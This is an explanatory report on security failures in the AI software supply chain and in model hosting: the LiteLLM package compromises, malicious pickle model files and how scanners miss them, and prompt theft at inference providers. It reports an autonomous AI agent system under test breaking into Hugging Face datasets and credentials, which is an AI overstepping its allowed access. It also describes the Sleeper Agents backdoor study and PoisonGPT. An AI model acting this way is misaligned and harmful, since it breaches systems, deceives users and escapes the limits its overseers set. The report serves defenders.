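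Attackers have gained access to live data through AI clusters. In the second Ray campaign, for example, they took the password to a live application's database.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system gained unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models but was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the software company Elastic, attributes the intrusion to OpenAI models undergoing a test called ExploitGym and reports that they got in through the system that processes datasets.

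### The Cosmos DB flaw

The closest cloud precedent is a 2021 flaw in Cosmos DB, a database service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft added notebooks to the service in 2019 so customers could analyse their data, and from February 2021 turned them on by default for new accounts.

Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* describes how the company's researchers opened a notebook on their own Cosmos DB account and obtained administrator rights inside its container. The firewall rules that restricted the notebook were in the same container, so the researchers deleted them. They could then reach an internal Azure service, from which they obtained certificates and private keys. They used these to connect to the system that managed the notebooks and obtain other customers' primary keys. Each key allowed its holder to read, change or delete everything in that customer's account.

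Microsoft turned the feature off within 48 hours of the report, according to Wiz's *ChaosDB*. The keys still worked, so Microsoft told more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers to replace theirs. Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) states that the company's investigation found no unauthorized access other than the researchers' own, and Microsoft warned only the customers whom the researchers might have affected. But Wiz argued that the flaw had been open for months, possibly years, and urged every customer to take precautions.

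SAP's platform had much the same weakness. In both cases, the provider relied on network restrictions that a customer's code could remove or evade from inside the customer's environment. Restrictions enforced on the host or on separate network equipment would have been harder to get around.

The table shows what crossed the boundary in each case, or could have crossed it in the researchers' demonstrations.

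| Case | Type of evidence | What crossed the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos DB, 2021 | Demonstration | Keys to other customers' databases |
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Demonstration | Cluster secrets, and the ability to replace other customers' applications |
| Replicate, 2024 | Demonstration | Customers' prompts and answers, which an attacker could change |
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Demonstration | Training data, code and keys to customers' accounts elsewhere |
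| DigitalOcean, with the 2024 NVIDIA flaw | Demonstration | Models, source code and customers' secrets |
| Vertex AI model uploads, 2026 | Demonstration | A customer's model going out, a malicious one coming back and an access token |
| Vertex AI Workbench, 2025–26 | Demonstration | A user's Google access token |
| Kestra, 2026 | Known attack | Other containers' settings, which can include passwords and keys |
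| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Known attack | Internal datasets and service credentials |

Most of the demonstrations come from companies that sell cloud security, but the affected companies confirmed and fixed the flaws. There is little evidence that criminals have used flaws like these to move between customers. Criminals may not need to, since stolen keys and open servers are easier to exploit. Providers could also have missed some attacks, especially if they kept few records of their internal traffic.

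The Cosmos DB keys gave access to stored data, whereas an attacker with access to Replicate's queue could have read customers' requests as they arrived and changed the answers. Replacing a key afterwards would not help a customer who had already acted on a false answer.

AI platforms also have fewer ways to respond. Microsoft could switch off the notebooks and keep selling the database, because running customers' code was an optional extra. Running customers' models is the core service of Hugging Face and Replicate, so they have to assume that some models contain hostile code and isolate it.

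## Compromised software packages and build pipelines

Hosting platforms expect some customers to upload hostile code, and they try to contain it. A company that installs an open-source package also runs a stranger's code, but usually without isolating it and on machines that hold the company's own keys.

### How one package brings in others

Most AI developers work in Python and get their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. When a developer asks for LiteLLM by name, the installer downloads the newest version and reads its list of dependencies, the other packages it needs. It then downloads those packages, their own dependencies and so on, so a developer who asked for one package may end up with dozens.

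A developer can also get LiteLLM without choosing to install it. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes how a researcher discovered a poisoned release in March 2026. The researcher's code editor, Cursor, had installed LiteLLM because an MCP plugin depended on it.

Dependencies accumulate across a whole AI system. Cesarano and Monperrus's stack of 48 typical open-source projects pulls in more than 11,000 packages, though a company that only calls a model over an API would need far fewer. The total doesn't show how many packages have serious flaws or how many a given program runs. It also doesn't show that AI software is worse than other software, since large web applications can pull in thousands of packages too.

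### The credentials in a build pipeline

An open-source project usually publishes new versions through a build pipeline. A service such as GitHub Actions starts a temporary machine, which copies the source code, tests it, scans it for known flaws, packages it and uploads the result to PyPI. The upload requires a credential, which many projects keep in an environment variable that every program in the same job can read. A security scanner that runs in that job can read the credential, although it doesn't need it.

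PyPI distributes whatever the holder of a project's publishing credential uploads, without checking that the package matches the project's public source code. Someone who steals the credential can therefore publish a new version that hasn't passed the project's code review or tests.

### March: a poisoned security scanner

Trivy is a free security scanner that many projects run in their pipelines. On March 19, 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP used a service account belonging to Trivy's developers to publish a malicious version, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). Pipelines on GitHub often request Trivy by a tag, a label such as a version number that the owner can move to different code. TeamPCP moved 75 of 76 tags to its own code, so even pipelines that requested an old version received the malicious one. On March 23, the group did the same with all 35 tags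 of another scanner, KICS, according to Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised*.

LiteLLM's pipeline also ran Trivy. According to Future AGI, which sells a competing gateway, the pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, and the malicious scanner stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. On March 24, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Dholakia and Jaffer found no malicious code in LiteLLM's main source code.

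In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's own code. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran alongside every Python program that used the same set of packages, even programs unrelated to LiteLLM. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the malware collected environment variables, remote login keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets, cryptocurrency wallets and command history. It encrypted these and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's that the attackers had registered the day before. It also installed a backdoor that regularly checked for further programs to run. On a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to start a privileged container on every machine, so one installation could compromise the whole cluster.

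In 2021, customers of Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests cover, lost credentials in much the same way. They ran Codecov's upload script in their build pipelines and often downloaded a fresh copy each time. An attacker extracted a credential from one of Codecov's Docker images and used it to alter the script. From January 31, the altered script sent the pipelines' environment variables to the attacker's server. The theft continued until April 1, when a customer noticed that the script's checksum, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, didn't match the one Codecov had published. Reuters reported that the attacker had used the stolen credentials to get into hundreds of customers' networks.

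One Codecov customer, the software company HashiCorp, found that the altered script had exposed the key it used to sign its releases. HashiCorp replaced the key and saw no sign of misuse. The kind of attack it had feared happened in March 2026, when TeamPCP published malware in LiteLLM's name five days after poisoning the scanner Trivy. As a result, LiteLLM's users lost their keys, even though they may never have run Trivy themselves.

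### October: a key that nobody revoked

The October compromise began with LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system whose AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. On May 27, somebody at LiteLLM put a settings file containing the platform's master key in a public repository. According to Wang, a LiteLLM engineer, colleagues quickly noticed, overwrote the file's history and identified that the key had to be revoked, but never revoked it. Overwriting the history made the key harder to find, but could not stop anyone who had already copied it from using it.

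On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token the agents used. The agents only needed to propose changes, but their token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and carried the owner's full rights. GitHub did not ask for a second factor because it exempts tokens of this kind from the extra checks it makes before sensitive actions.

The attacker then added automated workflows to LiteLLM's internal repositories. These collected whatever secrets the pipelines could reach, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. In *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, an analysis for the security company Socket, Zanki (2026) found traces of such workflows on GitHub. LiteLLM therefore might have noticed the intrusion during the 11 days before the supply chain attack.

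LiteLLM kept its release pipeline in a separate repository, with strict rules about who could approve changes. The attacker tried to get a change approved and failed, then used the owner's token to turn off the rules and pointed the pipeline at a malicious copy of LiteLLM's code. Normally, an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office also had to approve each release. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed this requirement so it could publish more often, and any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

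Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the device requirement anyway, and thinks the attacker used separate identities to attract less attention.

On October 21, LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0. The malware again started with every Python program, and *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports a backdoor that did the same. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists stolen items including passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database. On cloud machines, the malware also requested the machine's credentials from the metadata service, as Paige Thompson had done at Capital One.

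Installing a clean version over the malicious one was unsafe because Python's installer is itself a Python program, and running it could start the malware again. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, tells users to delete the malicious files first.

### Time online, downloads and stolen keys

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
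| How the attackers published them | Directly to PyPI, with a stolen publishing token | Through LiteLLM's pipeline, with stolen GitHub tokens |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Malicious for about two and a half hours |
| Downloads of the malicious versions | LiteLLM gave no figure | About 49,000, according to Wiz |

Sources disagree about how long the compromised LiteLLM packages were online in March. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) states that PyPI quarantined the packages, which stops people from installing them, after about 40 minutes and deleted them by 16:00 UTC. Future AGI puts the quarantine at about 11:25, which roughly agrees. An anonymous web page, *LiteLLM Backdoor* (2026), puts it at 13:25, nearly three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM's own advisory told anyone who had installed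 or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 that they might be affected. That window is the safest one for a company to use when checking its records, even if the packages were available for a much shorter time.

The scale of the March attack is also uncertain. LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month at the time, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from the AI company Mozilla.ai. That rate equals roughly 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, but many would have been of older versions, so the number of malicious downloads was probably lower.

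The timing of the October incident is clearer. LiteLLM published the release at about 11:40 UTC, noticed it shortly before 13:00 and had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to that registry. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads and refers to tens of thousands of users. The number of victims may be much smaller, since one company's automated systems can download the same package many times a day.

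Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the October attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run, a pattern Wiz associated with LLMjacking. A company that installed the release in the morning and learned of the compromise that afternoon may not have had time to change its keys first. By October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach from the October release. The March release led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data.

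Martin reports that Australian police have charged two men they believe are members of TeamPCP. The October attacker had not been identified at the time of the report.

### Why the repairs after March did not stop October

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline. It separated the release step from the rest, ran jobs in isolated environments and began signing its Docker images. LiteLLM (2026) also announced provenance attestations (signed records of where and how software was built) so that users could check that a release came from the company.

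LiteLLM also adopted trusted publishing, which replaces the permanent publishing token. *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026), a proposal to add it to Swift's package manager, explains how it works. The code-hosting site gives each publishing job a short-lived token that identifies the repository and workflow it came from. The registry accepts the package only if those details match what the maintainers have registered. A malicious scanner then has no permanent token to steal. If it runs in the publishing job itself, it might still be able to use the short-lived token, so it also matters that LiteLLM separated its releases from its other jobs.

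These changes would have made the March attack much harder. In October, however, the attacker changed the code that the workflow packaged. The malicious release still came from the registered repository and workflow, so it met the conditions for trusted publishing. LiteLLM enforced its approval rules through GitHub, where the owner's token could turn them off, and it had left that token in an experimental system outside the rebuilt pipeline.

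Two ordinary precautions would have stopped this attack earlier. Revoking the exposed master key in May would have kept the attacker from using it to enter the Agent Platform. Giving the agents a token that could only propose changes to particular repositories would not have kept the attacker out, but it would have prevented changes to the release rules. LiteLLM's outside audits did not prevent either mistake. The company announced an updated SOC 2 report, an auditor's assessment of its security controls, on September 8, according to its list of posts. By then, the exposed key had been working for more than three months.

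### What a signature can prove

A digital signature shows that someone with access to a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. A provenance attestation also identifies the repository and workflow that produced it. Neither can show that the code is harmless or that the person who started the build had permission to do so.

In March, users who required an attestation from LiteLLM's pipeline would have rejected both malicious versions if LiteLLM had been issuing attestations by then. Checking the Docker image's signature in October would have given users false reassurance, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed the image.

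LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23. In November, it switched to "keyless" signing, according to an update to its incident report (LiteLLM, 2026). A workflow now receives a short-lived certificate for each signature, so there is no stored key to steal. The verification command in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) now requires a certificate issued to LiteLLM's release workflow. That check might not have caught the October release, because the attacker had taken control of the workflow's repository.

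Comparing the published package with the public source code could have revealed both attacks. After March, Dholakia and Jaffer published the results of such a comparison for older versions. Few users have time to do this for every update, and the comparison is becoming harder for LiteLLM. The October malware was compiled into machine code, which people cannot easily read. LiteLLM has been rewriting parts of its gateway in Rust, a compiled language, so an unfamiliar compiled file looks less suspicious than it would in a package written entirely in Python.

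SolarWinds, a US software company, distributed the best-known malicious update to carry a valid signature. Its Orion software monitors computer networks, and many government agencies and large companies used it. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers, installed a program on the server that built Orion. When a build started, the program replaced one source file with an altered version, then restored the original afterwards. Developers who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished software with its real certificate and offered it to customers from March 2020.

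SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed the malicious updates. According to the White House, the attackers used the backdoor against nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation only in December, while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools.

At SolarWinds and at LiteLLM, the attackers altered what went into the build, so their code carried the company's signature. The SolarWinds attackers were spies who wanted to stay hidden. Their malware waited up to two weeks before contacting them, and they then chose which victims to pursue. The LiteLLM malware immediately began collecting credentials from every machine, and the company noticed within 80 minutes. A more patient attacker with the same access to LiteLLM's pipeline might have gone undetected for much longer.

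### What pinning would have prevented

Pinning a package means telling the installer to use one exact version instead of the newest. Developers can pin all of a program's dependencies in a lock file, which can also record a hash, or fingerprint, of each package's contents. If a package doesn't match its recorded hash, the installer refuses it. Mozilla.ai recommended pinning with hashes after the March attack, according to Arthur's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

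The table shows what different users would have received if they installed or started LiteLLM while the malicious versions were available.

| How the user installed LiteLLM | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| From PyPI, pinned to an earlier version | Clean | Clean |
| From PyPI, newest version | Malicious | Malicious |
| Through another package that did not pin it | Malicious | Malicious |
| Official Docker image, pinned to an earlier version | Clean | Clean |
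| Official Docker image, tagged "latest" or "main-stable" | Clean | Malicious |

The Docker image was clean in March because LiteLLM pinned the packages that went into it. In October, the attacker also published malicious images, and the "main-stable" tag pointed to one of them. This tag moves to new versions, so a company that thought it had chosen a stable release could have received the malware when its server restarted.

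Pinning could also have protected LiteLLM's own pipeline in March. A pinned copy of Trivy from before March 19 would not have stolen the publishing token. LiteLLM would have had to pin Trivy's GitHub component by hash, because TeamPCP had moved nearly all of its tags. In October, pinning at LiteLLM would not have helped, because the attacker got in with a stolen key and did not need a poisoned dependency.

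Pinning a version protects users only if they chose that version before the attack. Anyone who updated the pin to 1.107.0 on the morning of October 21 would have installed the malware, and its hash would have matched because the malicious file was the only version 1.107.0.

A company can reduce this risk by waiting a few days before installing new versions. Both malicious LiteLLM releases disappeared within hours, so waiting one day would have avoided them, though not the SolarWinds attack. Waiting also delays security fixes, and attackers were trying to exploit LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw within a week of its disclosure. A company could install security fixes at once and delay only other updates, but an attacker who controls a project's pipeline can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

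### The keys and the pace of AI packages

The techniques in these attacks are not specific to AI. TeamPCP began with general-purpose security scanners, and another campaign, in May 2026, mostly hit ordinary software packages. LiteLLM reports that this second campaign poisoned more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and two on PyPI. One of the two was the official package for using Mistral AI's models.

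AI packages can, however, give a thief more to steal. A laptop with an ordinary charting library installed may also hold cloud keys, but a gateway's database can hold many providers' keys, and the October malware was written to read them. Provider keys are also easier to sell than source code or documents, which a thief can profit from only by finding a buyer or extorting the owner.

AI developers also update their software unusually often. LiteLLM went from version 1.83 at the end of March to 1.107 in October, close to one numbered version a week. Users have a reason to update promptly because new versions often add support for new models. In September, LiteLLM published 12 posts announcing support for a model on the day the model was released. A company that wants to offer its staff the newest model immediately cannot easily wait three days before updating.

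The release pace also affected LiteLLM's own security, since the company relaxed the approval rule in October to publish more often. On November 2, it announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, which developers keep fixing for longer than usual. Cautious companies can use such a version to get security fixes without taking every new feature, but they still have to trust the pipeline that produces it.

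Some dependencies are also avoidable. The poisoned Mistral package did not affect LiteLLM, even though LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models. According to Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's developers wrote their own code to call Mistral's API and never installed the company's package.

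## Model files and hosted models supplied by others

LiteLLM could avoid Mistral's package, but a company that wants to use Mistral's models still has to get them from someone. If the developer has published the weights, the company can download them and run the model itself, which puts an outsider's file on its machines. Otherwise, it has to send its data to another company that runs the model.

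### Files that run code when they load

Model weights are numbers, but the file that holds them can also contain instructions. For years, most developers who used PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, saved their models with pickle, a general-purpose Python format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. One instruction makes Python look up a function by name, and another makes it call that function. PyTorch uses these instructions to turn stored data back into arrays of numbers.

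An attacker can name a different function, such as the one that runs operating system commands, and add a command that downloads malware. The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model, with the same permissions as the program loading the file. Wiz's altered copy of GPT-2 ran commands on Hugging Face's servers this way. The file can also contain a working model, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

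Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. The file begins with a table listing each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading program to run code.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models come with separate Python code, which Hugging Face's software runs if the user turns on the "trust remote code" setting. Other formats have their own weak points. In 2024, a researcher showed that llama-cpp-python, a library for running models on ordinary computers, would run code hidden in a model file's chat template, the text that specifies how to format a conversation.

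PyTorch's developers have also restricted pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default blocks calls to functions that are not on an approved list. Users could already turn this restriction on in earlier versions, but in April 2025 the developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file bypass it in version 2.5.1 and earlier. Users who had followed security advice to turn it on were therefore still at risk until they updated.

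Pickle remains common because many existing models and programs depend on it. Kellas and colleagues found in *PickleBall* (2025) that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the format.

### Malicious models and the scanners that miss them

In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran harmful code when loaded. One opened a connection that let a remote computer control the user's machine. The remote address belonged to a South Korean research network, so JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded the model, although it noted that researchers don't normally publish working attacks. Many of the other files may also have been experiments. JFrog's findings showed that anyone could publish such a file on the site, but not how many people these files had harmed.

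Later counts are much larger but harder to interpret. By April 2025, Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or nearly 4% of the repositories if each contained one model. A scanner can flag a file as suspicious for calling an unusual function, even when the call is legitimate. In March 2025, JFrog said that more than 96% of the models other scanners on Hugging Face had marked as malicious were harmless, and that its own scanner had found 25 malicious models the others had missed. JFrog was promoting its scanner at the time, but its claim is consistent with the small number of confirmed attacks.

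Scanners also miss harmful files. Picklescan, a free scanner that Hugging Face uses, reads a pickle file without running it and looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Picklescan had not flagged. Their creators had put the harmful instructions at the start of the file and damaged what followed. Python carries out the instructions in order, so it ran the attack before reaching the damaged part. Picklescan tried to check the whole file first, but the damage caused an error and it gave no warning. Hugging Face removed the models within a day, and Picklescan's developers fixed the problem.

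An attacker can also use a function that is not on the list. Liu and colleagues tested this systematically in *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) and found 22 ways in which five AI frameworks load pickle files, 19 of which existing scanners did not cover. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of them.

A list of permitted functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks functions that nobody has thought to forbid, but it can block legitimate models too. PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' tool, identifies which functions a particular kind of model needs and allows only those. In their tests, it rejected every malicious model but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones. A company that can get the same model in safetensors format avoids this trade-off.

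### What a checksum can show

A company that downloads a model can compare the file's checksum with the one its publisher lists. If they match, the company has the same file that the publisher uploaded. If the company recorded the checksum beforehand, the check can also reveal later tampering with a model hub. Hugging Face had to rule out such tampering after the intrusion of July 2026.

However, if the publisher is the attacker, the malicious file will have a matching checksum. Even an honest publisher may unknowingly release a model trained on poisoned data. The checksum depends only on the numbers in the file, so users can't use it to determine what data the model was trained on or how it will respond to a given question.

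In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated how a tampered model could pass for the original, using a model it called PoisonGPT. It changed one fact in GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under a name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test, and checking that the file had downloaded intact would not have revealed the change.

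Checking for a digital signature from EleutherAI would have exposed this impostor, because Mithril could not have produced one. But a signature cannot show that the genuine developer trained a model safely. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A buyer who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

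A developer could publish a signed record of the training data and the program that processed it. An outsider would have to trust the record or repeat the training, which can cost millions of dollars and may not produce exactly the same weights. Researchers have built tools that look for hidden triggers in weights, but a clean result does not prove that a model has none.

### Malicious images in the cloud

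Cloud customers have similarly long had to decide whether to trust a stranger's file. They can save time by starting a server from a public machine image, which is a copy of an operating system and its programs, or by downloading a container image from a registry such as Docker Hub.

In 2018, Docker removed 17 images that a single account had published. The images contained hidden cryptocurrency miners and other malicious code, and users had downloaded them more than five million times. The security company Kromtech estimated that the attackers had earned about $90,000. In 2020, the security company Mitiga found a miner in a Windows image that an unknown publisher had put in Amazon's catalogue of community images. A financial institution was running a server based on the image.

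A pickle file with a hidden command poses much the same threat as other malicious software. The harmful part is ordinary code, which an investigator can extract and read. A company can take the usual precautions of opening the file on an isolated machine that holds no access keys and blocking that machine's network connections.

Model weights are harder to inspect than a container image. An administrator can list every program in an image, compare each one with its publisher's copy and rebuild the image from its recipe, but a model contains billions of numbers, and nobody can identify the ones that store a particular fact or trigger. Monitoring can detect a cryptocurrency miner by the processor time it uses and the outside server it contacts, but a false answer takes no more computing power than a true one and needs no connection to the attacker.

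### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

A company that uses a hosted model does not have to load the model file, but it must trust the host with its data. Fireworks AI, a US company with more than 10,000 customers, runs open-weight models and helps customers train their own. It suffered two break-ins in October 2026.

Fireworks discovered the first on October 6, when it found someone using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the intruder had read secrets, such as keys and passwords, that a small number of customers had stored for model evaluation jobs. Fireworks began notifying customers the next day. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) notes that the company's first disclosure reported no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets.

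The second break-in at Fireworks AI began on October 23, when attackers compromised an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research and development machines. A day later, they used the provider to reach those machines and run an unauthorized program, which exposed more customer data. Companies often leave this kind of boundary between research machines and live data weak. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

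On November 9, Fireworks said the investigation of the first break-in had found that the intruder also reached customers' account and billing information and, for a limited number of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) appears to link the datasets to the second break-in instead. Fireworks attributed the first break-in to a financially motivated criminal group and described the breaches as part of the wider wave of LLMjacking. Thieves who want access to paid models may therefore also obtain a customer's training data.

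### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was one of the affected customers. It used Fireworks to run open-weight models in its product and to categorize chats for Insights, a feature that showed customers how they were using AI.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives this timeline. Fireworks told Notion on the evening of November 2 that criminals had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. By the next morning, Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks, and on November 4 it deleted its data there. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the criminals might also have accessed customer data. On November 8, it confirmed the final dataset, in which Notion found transcripts of customers' AI chats. Notion contacted the affected customers on November 9.

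The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. For most of them, the transcripts had no label naming the writer or workspace and did not include results from the AI's tools. This makes the data less useful to a thief, but people often put names in their chats. If someone had pasted in a password, the lack of a label would not stop a thief from using it. Notion told affected customers to replace any credentials they had entered.

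Notion disconnected from Fireworks quickly and so avoided sending it more data, but both break-ins had already happened. Notion's customers got no warning until at least 16 days after the theft, whichever break-in exposed their chats.

According to 杨, Fireworks said that its model-serving service kept no customer data by default, and that it had no evidence that prompts or answers from that service had leaked. The exposure of Notion's chats is consistent with this, because the chats came from the classification work for Insights and were evidently in a stored dataset. A rule against keeping live requests would not cover a dataset that a customer supplied for another job. A company that relies on such a promise therefore has to know which of the provider's services it covers.

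### Customers' keys at Fireworks

Some customers had also given Fireworks access to their own systems. *Fireworks AI Breach* (Marc David, 2026) describes two cases, one of them at Uber. An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts did not go off.

Cursor, the maker of the code editor, had given the model host Fireworks a key to a storage bucket of records from Cursor's coding agents. The records contained credentials that nobody had removed. After a breach at Fireworks, these credentials led to a software supply chain attack that put a tampered copy of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the cache for Cursor's extension marketplace.

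These cases resemble the Drift thefts. The customer's systems accept the supplier's key, so a login with it may not look suspicious. Address restrictions don't stop a thief who works from the supplier's machines. A customer can still limit the loss by putting only the data needed for the current job in the shared bucket and removing any credentials from that data first.

### Two million prompts with bait

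Notion knew what it had lost because Fireworks identified the stolen files. Customers usually cannot find out whether someone has read their prompts on another company's servers. HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, tested this with canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports the results.

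From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained bait such as web links, server names, passwords and Amazon keys, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. The Amazon keys worked but belonged to empty accounts. The team put each secret in only one prompt, so if a person or program used it, the team knew which prompt had been read and where the team had sent it.

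Intruders copied customers' requests from at least three companies that host models. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys.

The attacker tested some keys within hours, looked for storage buckets and other secrets, and tried to create new users and Bedrock keys, which would have been useful for LLMjacking. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that one attacker appears to have compromised two of the hosts, because someone used both hosts' secrets from the same rented server.

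Other leaks did not involve a break-in. Some online marketplaces send each request for a model to the cheapest reseller. Dragos found that sellers had turned on logging and were collecting customers' prompts. One seller, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. The same person tested several Amazon keys. The team had sent one of those keys through a different service, which was passing some requests to the marketplace without telling its customers. That service has since told Dragos that it stopped.

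The team also found that the systems of an unnamed Chinese AI developer opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. They opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", settings that are supposed to stop providers from keeping the text. Prompts sent to the developer's models at US hosting companies triggered the same activity.

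In one case, someone posted a secret link in Feishu, a Chinese workplace chat program, 24 days after the team sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people opened it on three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so it concluded that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the prompt.

### What the bait proves about each provider

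The use of an Amazon key from a customer's prompt is strong evidence of theft, because no honest provider needs to log in with it. But that alone doesn't show where along its route the prompt was read. In the largest breach, Dragos could narrow down the location because the attacker had keys from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying requests as they arrived.

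Opening a link is weaker evidence, because security software often visits links automatically to check for malware, and a search service may also have a reason to visit one. On November 24, the Chinese developer MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax turned this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, MiniMax found no other sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

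MiniMax was responding to a report from OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many model hosts. The notice does not establish that MiniMax is the developer Dragos described. An automatic security check could explain thousands of visits to links, but it would not explain well why people opened the link in Feishu weeks later. Storing only links can also do harm, because a private link often lets anyone who has it open the document.

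Dragos said that attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the three hosts processed them alongside the bait. Dragos did not observe the theft of any real request, but the inference is sound for periods when the attacker was taking everything. Its figures don't show what share of all prompts attackers steal, because the largest theft happened in a few short periods and the team chose which services to test.

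A provider that set off no alarm may still be unsafe. An attacker who wanted business plans might have ignored the Amazon keys, and a dishonest provider could have stored prompts without opening the links. Dragos did not name the breached hosts, so customers cannot use the study to choose a provider.

### OpenRouter and promises not to keep data

OpenRouter is a third-party AI gateway that offers more than 600 models from over 80 providers through a single interface, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). It can choose a provider for each request by price, speed or the customer's privacy settings.

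On November 22, three days after Dragos published its study, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. OpenRouter also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection for one model). The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenRouter removed the status from some endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 is not the number of endpoints found to have retained data.

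OpenRouter did not name the providers it had removed. They may not be the three hosts that Dragos found had been breached, since OpenRouter was also dealing with providers that had ignored their data policies. It linked to security notices from Novita, Phala and Together, but did not say whether it had removed them.

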